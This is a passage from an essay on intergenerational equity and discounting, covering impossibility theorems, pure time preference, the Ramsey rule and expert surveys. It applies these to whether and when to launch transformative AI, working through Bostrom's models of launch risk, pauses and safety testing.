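Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this lack of an explicit rule is unavoidable. His proof starts by supposing that the ranking is measurable, which here means that there is a well-defined probability that one randomly drawn stream ranks at least as high as another. Two streams are then drawn by giving each generation a random wellbeing between 0 and 1. Because reordering finitely many generations never changes which stream ranks higher, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, a standard theorem in probability, implies that the first stream ranks higher with probability 0 or 1. The same is true of the second, and by symmetry the two probabilities are equal. They cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams tie with probability 1.

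It follows that almost every stream ties with some particular stream s. Some set of these streams makes up more than half of all possible streams and leaves each generation a little room for improvement. If we make every generation in these streams slightly better off, by amounts that shrink fast enough for later generations, the new set is as large as the original. By Pareto sensitivity, every stream in the new set ranks above s, so the two sets have no stream in common. This is impossible because each set makes up more than half of all possible streams, so the ranking cannot be measurable.

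Proving that a non-measurable object exists requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many selections can be made without a rule for making them. Zame shows that the weaker axioms behind almost all of formal economics are not enough to prove or disprove that a complete ranking of this kind exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it passes the tests.

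Zame's preliminary result that any such ranking must tie almost all pairs of streams was wrong. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in which only reorderings of the same stream tie, so a complete ranking could be very decisive. Zame's later theorems still hold because they use the faulty step only after assuming measurability, which makes it valid.

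Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using only streams of zeros and ones. Given an endless list of dates, one stream switches between good and bad periods at each date, and a companion stream is good whenever the first is bad. A complete ranking determines whether the companion ranks higher. Lauwers shows that, for any such list, deleting suitable dates changes the answer, and that a ranking with this property again has no explicit description. His proof requires Pareto sensitivity only when infinitely many generations gain. He compares Svensson's result to learning that a treasure exists but not where it is, and adds that nobody will ever find this treasure. The image comes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl.

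| Criterion | Anonymous? | Pareto-sensitive? | Ranks every pair? | Explicit rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Svensson's rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Giving up completeness or some equality

Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, concludes that economists must either accept incomplete rankings or compromise on equal treatment and sensitivity. Incomplete rankings leave many pairs of wellbeing streams unranked. If every generation's wellbeing is random, for example, overtaking almost certainly cannot rank two streams, because which one has the higher running total keeps changing. In economic models, however, policies rarely produce such streams. They usually lead towards a steady level of wellbeing, and overtaking can rank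 any two streams that settle quickly at different levels.

Another incomplete criterion, which Zame calls the patient limit, ranks one stream above another if the first has the higher discounted sum at every discount rate close enough to zero. In the running example, waiting has the higher sum whenever each generation gets more than about 62% of the weight of the one before, so the patient limit also ranks waiting higher. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys many such criteria, as well as core rankings that any acceptable criterion must agree with.

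Geir Asheim and his co-authors instead replaced anonymity with a less demanding test, which Asheim and Bertil Tungodden introduced in 2005 as Hammond equity for the future. It applies when the present generation makes a sacrifice that benefits later generations and still remains better off than they are. Suppose one policy gives successive generations wellbeing levels of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) and another gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.6, …). Under the second policy, the present generation gives up 0.2 and every later one gains 0.1. The test requires that the second policy not rank lower than the first, and the stricter version that Lauwers states requires that it rank higher. An egalitarian can accept this because the gap narrows, and someone who simply adds up wellbeing can accept it because an endless series of gains outweighs a single loss.

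Discounted sums fail the test. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the unequal stream scores 0.737 and the more equal one 0.659. A lower rate would reverse this ranking, but at any positive rate, some gains to later generations are too small to outweigh the sacrifice. Chichilnisky's mixture of a discounted sum and a long-run level fails for the same reason. Overtaking, maximin and the long-run average all pass.

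Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden's criteria based on this test assign numerical scores, so by Basu and Mitra's theorem they cannot be both anonymous and Pareto-sensitive. They give up Pareto sensitivity when the present is better off than the future. If every later generation has a well-being of 0.5, raising the first generation's from 0.7 to 0.9 does not improve the score. So if launching transformative AI enriched people now but left their descendants permanently poorer, the enrichment would not raise the score.

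### Whether a finite future removes the conflict

If humanity lasts exactly 1,000 generations, none of the theorems applies, and an equal-weight sum is anonymous, Pareto-sensitive, complete and continuous. The sum is 720 for launching and about 855 for waiting. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, describe the future population as large but finite and argue that infinite models should be limits of finite ones.

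The infinite case still matters because an equal-weight sum needs an end date, which nobody knows, and its ranking can depend on that date. For the two alternating streams, the sum favours one if humanity lasts an odd number of generations and the other if it lasts an even number. The pairs that overtaking cannot rank are those for which the finite sum's ranking keeps changing as the end date moves later.

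A model with finitely many generations can be extended to an infinite future in more than one way. As the number of generations grows, each one's share of an average shrinks towards zero, so the limit of the average gives no weight to the first generation. Comparing totals at each possible end date still counts that generation's loss. Khan and Stinchcombe take the average-based approach and treat a gain to a vanishing share of generations as negligible. They also show that indifference to swapping a few generations is a weak test of equality, because a criterion can pass it by giving negligible weight to any single generation while putting nearly all its weight on the earlier half of a very long future. They therefore also require indifference to swapping the early half with the late half.

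Chichilnisky and colleagues respond to the impossibility results by including the chance of extinction. An impartial observer cannot have an equal chance of being each person who might ever live if there are infinitely many such people. They instead give everyone the same chance on condition that their generation comes to exist. This lottery is well defined if the expected total number of people is finite. If wellbeing also has upper and lower limits, expected total wellbeing is finite too, and Koopmans's argument no longer shows that the planner must discount for time alone.

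That condition can fail even if extinction is certain. If the chance of reaching generation t were 1/t, humanity would certainly die out eventually, but the expected number of generations would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The chance of survival has to fall faster than 1/t, as it does under any constant yearly risk of extinction.

Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that human action has a negligible effect on the risk, because they are considering natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. That assumption does not fit transformative AI, which could end humanity or, as Bostrom suggests, protect it from other dangers. An equal-weight expected total can still be used to compare policies that change the risk, provided the total is finite under each policy. If a successful launch could reduce later risks quickly enough to make the expected number of generations infinite, the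 totals for launching and waiting would both be infinite, so they could not be compared. Waiting would still rank higher under overtaking in the running example, because overtaking compares only the totals up to each generation, which stay finite.

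## How discounting removes later generations from the decision

A discounted sum stays finite if wellbeing has a ceiling, but it gives almost no weight to people born late enough. How soon the weight becomes that small depends on the discount rate. The rates that economists quote discount a benefit both because it comes later and because the people who receive it will probably be richer. Richer people gain less from extra income, but they do not lose less by dying, so the distinction between these two reasons matters a great deal when a policy might end humanity.

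### The threshold in the running example

The score is u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …, where β is the weight of each generation relative to the one before. If ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference and a generation lasts 30 years, then β = e^(−30ρ). At 1% a year, β is 0.74, and people born ten generations after the first get 5% of its weight.

The first generation loses 0.22 by waiting, and every later one gains 0.135. The later generations' weights add up to β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β). Waiting therefore ranks higher if 0.135 × β/(1 − β) exceeds 0.22, so all later generations together must have more than 1.63 times the weight of the first. The two options rank equally when β is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.135), or about 0.62, which corresponds to a yearly discount rate of −ln(0.62)/30, or about 1.6%. The planner waits at any lower rate and launches now at any higher one.

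The threshold depends on the invented numbers, and some of them matter more than others.

| Version of the example | Loss to the first generation from waiting | Gain to each later generation | Waiting ranks higher below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.135 | 1.6% |
| Waiting cuts the risk only to 15% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.6% |
| Waiting removes the risk | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2.0% |
| An immediate launch has a 40% risk | 0.04 | 0.315 | 7.3% |

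The length of the delay matters most. Halving the delay doubles the discount rate below which the planner would wait, so if a two-year delay improved safety as much as a 30-year one, the planner would wait at any rate below about 24%. Two years would probably improve safety less, but even at 3% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Pure time preference is therefore a strong reason against waiting a generation but a weak one against the delay of a year or two that Amodei discusses.

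### Discounting consumption

Cost-benefit analysis usually discounts consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, measured in money. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, warned that the discount rate for money can differ from the rate for wellbeing, because a pound is worth less to someone who already spends more. The formula that now carries his name connects the two rates:

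r = ρ + ηg

- r is the yearly discount rate for consumption.
- ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, which applies to wellbeing.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. If η is 1, a dollar adds half as much wellbeing for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it adds a quarter as much.

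The rule can be derived from a small project that takes some consumption from people today and gives some to people t years from now. Because of growth, an extra dollar then brings only e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing as it does today. Pure time preference multiplies the weight of that wellbeing by e^(−ρt). The product is e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), which is a discount at the rate ρ + ηg.

A quoted discount rate reveals little about how its author values later people. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* compares the figures Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used in a well-known dispute over climate policy. Stern used a rate of pure time preference (ρ) of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a ρ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5%. Only 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gap come from pure time preference, and the other 2.7 come from Nordhaus's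 higher growth forecast and higher η. At 5%, a dollar 30 years from now counts for 22 cents, but Nordhaus's ρ still gives the wellbeing of people at that date 74% of full weight. Stern and Nordhaus would both wait in the running example.

The second term, ηg, can also be negative. If later people are poorer, an extra dollar is worth more to them than to people now, so the term raises the weight of their consumption.

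### What rapid growth does to the rule

Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year while human decisions remain the bottleneck. With ρ at 1% and η at 2, that gives a discount rate of 4.5%, so a dollar 30 years from now counts for 26 cents. If transformative AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 1% + 2 × 10% = 21%, and the dollar would count for less than a fifth of a cent. Setting pure time preference to zero would hardly change this, because the rate would still be 20% and the dollar would count for a quarter of a cent.

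This is reasonable for income. After 30 years of such growth, people would consume 20 times as much as today, and with an η of 2, an extra dollar would do them 1/400 as much good. A planner has little reason to ask people today to consume less so that their richer descendants can consume slightly more.

Growth makes later people's survival more valuable, even though it makes extra income worth less to them. Suppose a person's wellbeing is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so that η is 2. Before a launch, people in the running example consume 2 and have a wellbeing of 0.5. A twentyfold rise in consumption, to 40, brings wellbeing to 0.975. An extra unit of consumption then adds only 1/400 as much wellbeing as before, but death takes away 0.975 instead of 0.5. Only ρ can reduce the weight given to later deaths, and an analyst who discounted those deaths at 21% would undervalue these people's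 survival by a factor of about 400 over 30 years.

An analyst can still work in money by first asking how much consumption a year of life is worth to the people who will live it. In this example, that value rises from one year's consumption to 39 years' consumption at the new, higher level, which more than offsets the discount.

Another common defence of discounting is that a government expecting to harm people in 20 years can invest a small sum now, which will grow enough to compensate them. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, accepts that this makes later harms cheaper to compensate, but points out that this is irrelevant if nobody will pay the compensation. After a failed AI launch, there would be nobody to receive it.

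The Ramsey rule also assumes that the project is too small to change the growth rate. Greaves calls the rule a first-order approximation and reports Stern's advice to compare total welfare directly when a policy would change the whole path of consumption. An AI launch that might multiply growth or end it is such a policy.

Chichilnisky's comparison between the earth and an apartment is also a calculation about output. Her sum is so low that it would require a discount rate of about 10%, not 5%. Destroying the earth would also eliminate all later output, not just one year's. At 5%, with output growing by 2% a year from today's $100 trillion, everything produced from year 200 onwards would be worth about $10.6 trillion today. That is roughly a tenth of the world's current annual output, still a very low price for the planet. The calculation includes only what people would have produced, not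 what their lives would have been worth to them.

### Arguments for pure time preference

Because the ηg term does not apply to survival, the case for launching early has to depend on ρ. Economists have given mathematical and moral reasons for setting ρ above zero.

The mathematical argument for a positive discount rate, which Arrow accepted, comes from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. His conditions include continuity, sensitivity to changes in wellbeing, and stationarity, which means roughly that if two streams start with the same generation, removing it and moving everyone else forward one place leaves the ranking unchanged. A planner can keep all these conditions and still discount very little, because any positive rate satisfies the theorem, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, a point Greaves takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta. In the running example, every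 rate between zero and 1.6% favours waiting, so the theorem does not support an early launch.

Another argument against a zero rate is that it requires too much saving. Ramsey showed that a nation that does not discount should save until the amount saved, multiplied by the wellbeing that an extra pound of spending would add, equals the gap between present wellbeing and bliss. On his illustrative scale, bliss is 8, and a family that spends £200 a year has a wellbeing of 3, which leaves a gap of 5. An extra pound of spending would add about 1/60, so the family should save £300 of a £500 income (300/60 = 5). Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow later calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save over two-thirds of their income.

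Greaves notes that a zero rate demands less saving if technical progress is faster or if the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer (a higher η). With growth of 10% a year and an η of 2, it would demand much less, because the planner would save only for returns above 20% a year. Parfit objects that people who worry about excessive sacrifice believe in a limit on what one generation owes to others, not in a steady decline in the importance of later people. In his example, a generation can prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one later, and both options require the same sacrifice. A discount rate can still favour preventing the small one.

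A planner could apply such a limit directly. Whatever the discount rate, a limit of 0.25 would require the first generation to accept the 0.22 loss from waiting, while a limit of 0.2 would not. The worry about sacrifice has some force here. Greaves observes that the present generation would be saving for people richer than itself, unlike rich people who give to the poor. Waiting likewise leaves the first generation at 0.5 for the sake of people who can expect 0.855.

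Some economists defend discounting on democratic grounds. Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, and citizens do seem to discount the future. Nordhaus accused Stern of taking the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner" instead of accepting the rate seen in financial markets. Parfit replies that whether a government should obey a majority is a separate question from whether the majority is right. Greaves adds that people's discounting of their own old age does not show how they would weigh other people's lives. She also quotes the economist Arthur Pigou, who thought a government was a trustee for the unborn as well as an agent of voters. This dispute is about who has the authority to decide, so it does not settle which rate a conscientious voter should support.

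The remaining argument is that it is permissible to favour those close to us. Parents may put their children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its own children before remote descendants. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons of this kind. (Delta is another common symbol for ρ.) Parfit had already raised two difficulties. First, concern for kin should level off, since the fifteenth generation is hardly closer to us than the sixteenth, whereas a constant discount rate keeps reducing the weight given to later generations forever. Second, partiality does not seem to excuse grave harms. If a government expects nuclear tests to kill several people, it would be wrong to move the tests to another ocean because the victims there would be foreigners.

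The answer in the running example changes if the weights eventually level off. Suppose the second generation has half the first's weight and every later generation has a quarter. Waiting then ranks higher if humanity lasts at least seven generations, or 210 years, even though the weights fall faster at first than they do under a discount rate of 2% a year.

### Arguments against it

The main argument against pure time preference appeals to impartiality, which Sidgwick and Ramsey defended. Ramsey attributed discounting to "weakness of the imagination". Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why the year of the cure should matter.

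She also describes a case devised by the economist Tyler Cowen. Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, so the later life seems clearly preferable. But at a discount rate of 3% a year, a life 100 years later must be about 20 times as good to score as highly as the earlier one.

Defenders of discounting can reply that their formula describes what the present generation is permitted to choose, not which outcome is best. That answers both objections, but it weakens the case for discounting as a welfare criterion. Critics say that if discounting expresses a permission to favour ourselves, a planner should rank outcomes impartially and state the permission separately.

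Discounting is also hard to apply consistently over time. If the discount extends to the past, deaths centuries ago were worse than deaths today, which is absurd. If it covers only the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasures heavily but gives past and present ones equal weight. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he wishes he hadn't. Foreseeable regret is a less serious problem than making a plan one will later abandon. It is also a weak objection in the case of AI, because people living after a successful early launch would have no reason to regret it, and nobody would survive a failed one.

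Parfit objects more broadly that discount rates combine several distinct considerations. Later effects are often less certain, and later people are often richer, but neither difference grows at a fixed percentage per year. His example is deaths from escaped radiation. He writes that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The ratio is actually about 285 million to one, but the conclusion is still hard to accept. If someone believes that medicine will have made such deaths far less likely by then, that is a reason to lower the estimate of how many people will die, but it is no reason to care less about those who do.

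Putting extinction risk into the discount rate would hide the risk that AI policy is meant to change. A practical argument for doing so is that analysts cannot model everything separately. A philosopher in a survey discussed below thought it best to model risk explicitly, but found it reasonable to include extinction risk in the discount rate when a policy is this complex.

### What experts recommend

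*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. It identified 627 possible experts and used responses from 197, of whom 185 gave numerical answers. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues) put the same questions to philosophers. Both surveys asked about public projects with effects more than 100 years ahead.

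| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (with numbers) | 197 (185) | 29 (15) |
| Median pure time preference | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share choosing zero | 25% | 64% |
| Median η | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Median discount rate for consumption | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The two groups gave the same average discount rate for consumption, 2.27%, and most members of both accepted 2%. But they differed on how to discount wellbeing. Philosophers tended to choose a lower ρ, and their median η was higher. These differences partly cancel out when consumption grows, but not in decisions about whether later people will live. The philosophers' figures rest on very few answers, as few as ten for some questions.

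Even among the economists, views on the rate of pure time preference varied widely, from 0 to 8%, with an average of 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the UN climate panel's claim that there is a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. Still, the median and the average are both below 1.6%, so a planner who adopted either would wait in the running example.

The recommended consumption discount rates apply less well to the AI example, which assumes growth of 10% a year. The economists answered in 2014, when their median forecast of long-run growth was 1.6% a year and their highest was 5%. With growth of 10%, their median ρ and η would give a consumption discount rate of 10.5% instead of 2%. Several respondents in both groups also pointed out that publishing on discounting does not make someone an authority on what one generation owes another.

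### Rates that decline over time

Many economists would discount the distant future at a lower rate than the next few decades, and some governments already do. One reason is uncertainty about growth. If a planner does not know how rich later people will be, the cases in which they are poor matter most, because an extra dollar is worth most to them in those cases.

Suppose growth is equally likely to be 10% or 1.75% a year, with ρ at 1% and η at 2. The discount rate is then either 21% or 4.5%. To value a future dollar, the planner should average its weights under the two rates. After 30 years, a dollar counts for 0.18 cents in one case and 26 cents in the other, or 13 cents on average. This is equivalent to a constant rate of 6.8%, well below the 12.75% average of the two rates. Over 100 years the equivalent rate is 5.2%, and it keeps falling towards 4.5%. The possibility of an AI boom therefore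 reduces the value of saving for later generations much less than a confident forecast of one would.

Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that if the right discount rate is uncertain, we should average the discount factors, which makes the effective rate fall over time toward the lowest possible rate. Christian Gollier replied that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result, a rate that rises over time. According to Greaves, most participants in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why and under what conditions it holds.

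Weitzman's method can also change the choice between launching and waiting. A planner who gives equal credence to a ρ of 0.5% and a ρ of 3% would launch now if they used the average rate, 1.75%. If they instead average the weights, as Weitzman's method does, later generations together have 3.4 times the weight of the first, well above the 1.63 times needed to favour waiting. That margin nearly disappears if the planner first scales each set of weights to add up to 1. Philosophers also disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty like a gamble.

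Declining discount rates have a drawback that Ramsey recognised. If the rate is higher for the first 50 years than afterwards, people today will use the low rate to compare wellbeing at two distant dates, while people alive at the earlier date will use the high one. Suppose every generation discounts wellbeing at 4% a year for its first 50 years and 0.5% after that. If a generation 90 years from now faces the choice in the running example, people today would want it to wait, but it would choose to launch.

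## Counting only people who are alive now

The existing-people criterion gives no weight to anyone born after the decision, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later generations gradually. This makes the criterion a stricter dictatorship of the present than a discounted sum, because the welfare of later generations cannot decide between two options that score equally for people alive now. If everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life, humanity would die out, and the criterion's score would fall only by whatever distress this caused the living.

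### Why someone might leave out future people

The criterion rests on the idea that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, a failed launch harms the people it kills, who lose the rest of their lives, but not the people who would have been born afterwards, because they never exist. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Some versions also count future people who will exist whatever we choose, but this makes little difference in the long run. The date of an AI launch would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone would exist under both an early and a late launch.

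That fact leads to a well-known objection. Suppose an early launch produced people in 2200 whose lives were barely worth living, while a later launch would have produced different people with wonderful lives. The early launch would not be worse for the people with poor lives, because they would otherwise never have existed. Elliott notes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that philosophers have long considered this non-identity problem, which Parfit set out in 1984, the most serious objection to person-affecting views. A growing number of philosophers now accept that creating the people with poor lives would be permissible. Others have developed "wide" person-affecting views that avoid this conclusion, but Elliott argues that a dilemma based on the same problem still threatens these views.

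Bostrom adopts the criterion to see what it implies by itself, without endorsing it as the whole of ethics. When he posted his paper on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that the criterion might be one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories share influence.

### How much risk a longer life would justify

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. By his figures, the average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 after a successful launch. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

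The general formula uses hazard rates. Someone who faces a constant chance m of dying each year can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before a launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, which is the same as

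x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row shows the case where AI adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop. In that case, if quality of life doesn't improve, the highest risk worth taking is one in three.

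Pure time preference also lowers the limit. Discounting each future year's wellbeing at 3% has the same effect on the total as adding three percentage points to the yearly chance of death. The 40 years shrink to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2, and the 1,400 shrink to 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The limit falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. (The first generation's limit in the running example is also about 44%, by coincidence.) A higher discount rate favoured launching now in the running example, but here it makes a launch less attractive, because the main benefit is centuries of extra life for people alive now, and most of those centuries are far away.

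The 97% figure is a break-even point. Bostrom told a reader that it shows only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk if the assumptions held, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The figure comes from comparing launching now only with never launching, but a later launch might be better than either.

### When to launch

Suppose that safety work reduces the launch risk p at a proportional rate s. If p is 50% and s is 10% a year, the risk is falling by about five percentage points a year. Waiting a little longer then has three effects on the life expectancy of people now alive, each measured here per year of waiting:

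- They live one more year before the launch.
- Their chance of surviving the launch rises by s × p, which is worth s × p/m₁ years.
- A fraction m₀ of them die, and each loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have offered on average.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as 1 + s × p/m₁ is greater than m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁. The two sides are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

The planner should launch when the risk falls to this threshold, or immediately if the risk is already lower. With a life expectancy of 40 years before launch and 1,400 years after, and s at 10%, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to that level.

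At a risk of 50%, a year of waiting adds about 71 years to life expectancy and costs 17.5. At 19%, the gain and the cost are both about 28 years. The full wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. If safety work makes no progress, s is zero and the threshold is again 97%. (With a yearly risk of extinction in place of individual mortality, the same rule serves a planner who cares about humanity's whole future.)

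Bostrom's results for different rates of progress follow the same rule. His 10% means that a tenth of the risk disappears each year, which is a continuous rate slightly above 10%, so he gets 9.4 years instead of 9.5.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
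| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, the optimal wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the safety work is finished quickly, so a short wait is enough.

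With a constant death rate, a planner who repeated this calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever. A year later the threshold would be the same and the risk lower, so the remaining wait would be a year shorter. But in practice the group that counts would change, because babies born during the wait would gain full weight at birth, and they have the least reason to hurry. Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades.

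### Quality of life, risk aversion and priority to the worse off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows a single case, in which the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount of 3% a year on wellbeing | 11.3 years | 15% |
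| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

The prospect of better lives after a launch justifies launching earlier, but only up to a point. Even if success promised unlimited wellbeing, a planner with a 3% discount rate should not launch at a risk above about 35% while that risk was falling by 10% a year. Above that level, waiting would raise the chance of success faster than deaths and discounting reduced its value. Bostrom assumes how much quality of life would improve, whereas the economist Charles Jones derives the improvement from growth in consumption.

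A large enough improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. If only the length of life changes, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

Diminishing value means an extra decade matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore raises each person's discounted total of quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. Someone with these preferences would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied the total by more than about 2.6. This caution is fairly mild, so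 it changes the dates only slightly.

These results are all for an average person, but people differ greatly in how long they can expect to live. Under the timing rule, without discounting or changes in quality, someone who expects to live eight more years should accept an immediate launch at any risk below 55%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 14%, which takes 13 years if it starts at 50%. Counting only people who are alive now therefore still requires settling a conflict between the old and the young.

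According to Bostrom, prioritarian criteria, which give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failure and less time to wait. This depends on what makes someone worse off. If a life is complete at about 70, as some people think, the old have already had a full life and an early launch mainly endangers the young, so the planner should wait much longer.

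Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He suspects its supporters confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often accompany it, which a successful AI launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

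Safety is unlikely to improve at a constant rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. Until someone can build superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists but before its developers deploy it widely, researchers can test the real system and use it to help. He expects very fast progress at the start of this second period, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

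In one of his eight scenarios, the capability arrives in five years and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. It then falls by 70% a year for almost four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the capability arrives, during which the risk falls from about 30% to 15%. The pause ends when the rate drops from 25% to 10% a year, because slower progress raises the threshold for launching and a risk of 15% is no longer too high.

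If the planner can also shorten the first period, the best plan in the model is often to do so. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 20%, the best plan without acceleration is to launch 5.3 years from now at a risk of about 8%. With acceleration, the planner skips the five-year first period, pauses for 1.3 years and launches at a risk of about 10%. People alive now accept two more percentage points of risk and get the benefits four years sooner. People born later would face the extra risk and gain almost nothing from the earlier date. At an initial risk of 50%, acceleration brings the launch forward by only about two years, because the pause then has to last about four years instead of 1.3.

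Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption that safety work is most productive just after the capability arrives. That is plausible, but his rates of safety progress are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones. He also assumes that hurrying through the first period does not make the system more dangerous. If haste left developers with a system they understood less well, the case for acceleration would weaken.

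In his final model, the planner is also uncertain about the risk itself. The planner begins with seven equally likely levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The planner launches sooner after passes and later after failures instead of fixing a date in advance, so tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where the capability already exists, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

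Bostrom says that none of this, by itself, supports a particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. A pause could also push the work to less careful developers or the military, or turn into a permanent ban. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months.

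### How much depends on the assumed lifespan and death rate

Several LessWrong readers objected that the assumed lifespan determines the answer. One called the 1,400 years arbitrary and argued that a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case. That is right about the choice between launching now and never launching, but wrong about when to launch. Even with an unlimited lifespan, the risk threshold for launching in the main example would rise only from 19.4% to 20%, and the wait would shorten by less than four months. But if success meant only 60 years of life, the planner should wait about 20 years, until the risk was below 7%.

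The death rate during the wait matters just as much. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years of life if their chance of dying stays constant, but real death rates are low for most of life and then rise steeply. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7% and the best wait from a risk of 50% lengthens to about 20 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the 2.5% rate greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies that 22% of people now alive will die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the present rate.

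Other readers thought the paper should have estimated the chance of long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which ordinary medicine has cut the yearly death rate to one in 1,400 by the time the capability arrives, which lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 6.1 years. But he does not estimate how likely this case is. He replied that advances in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at very low temperatures for later revival, would be good reasons to wait longer. He added that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

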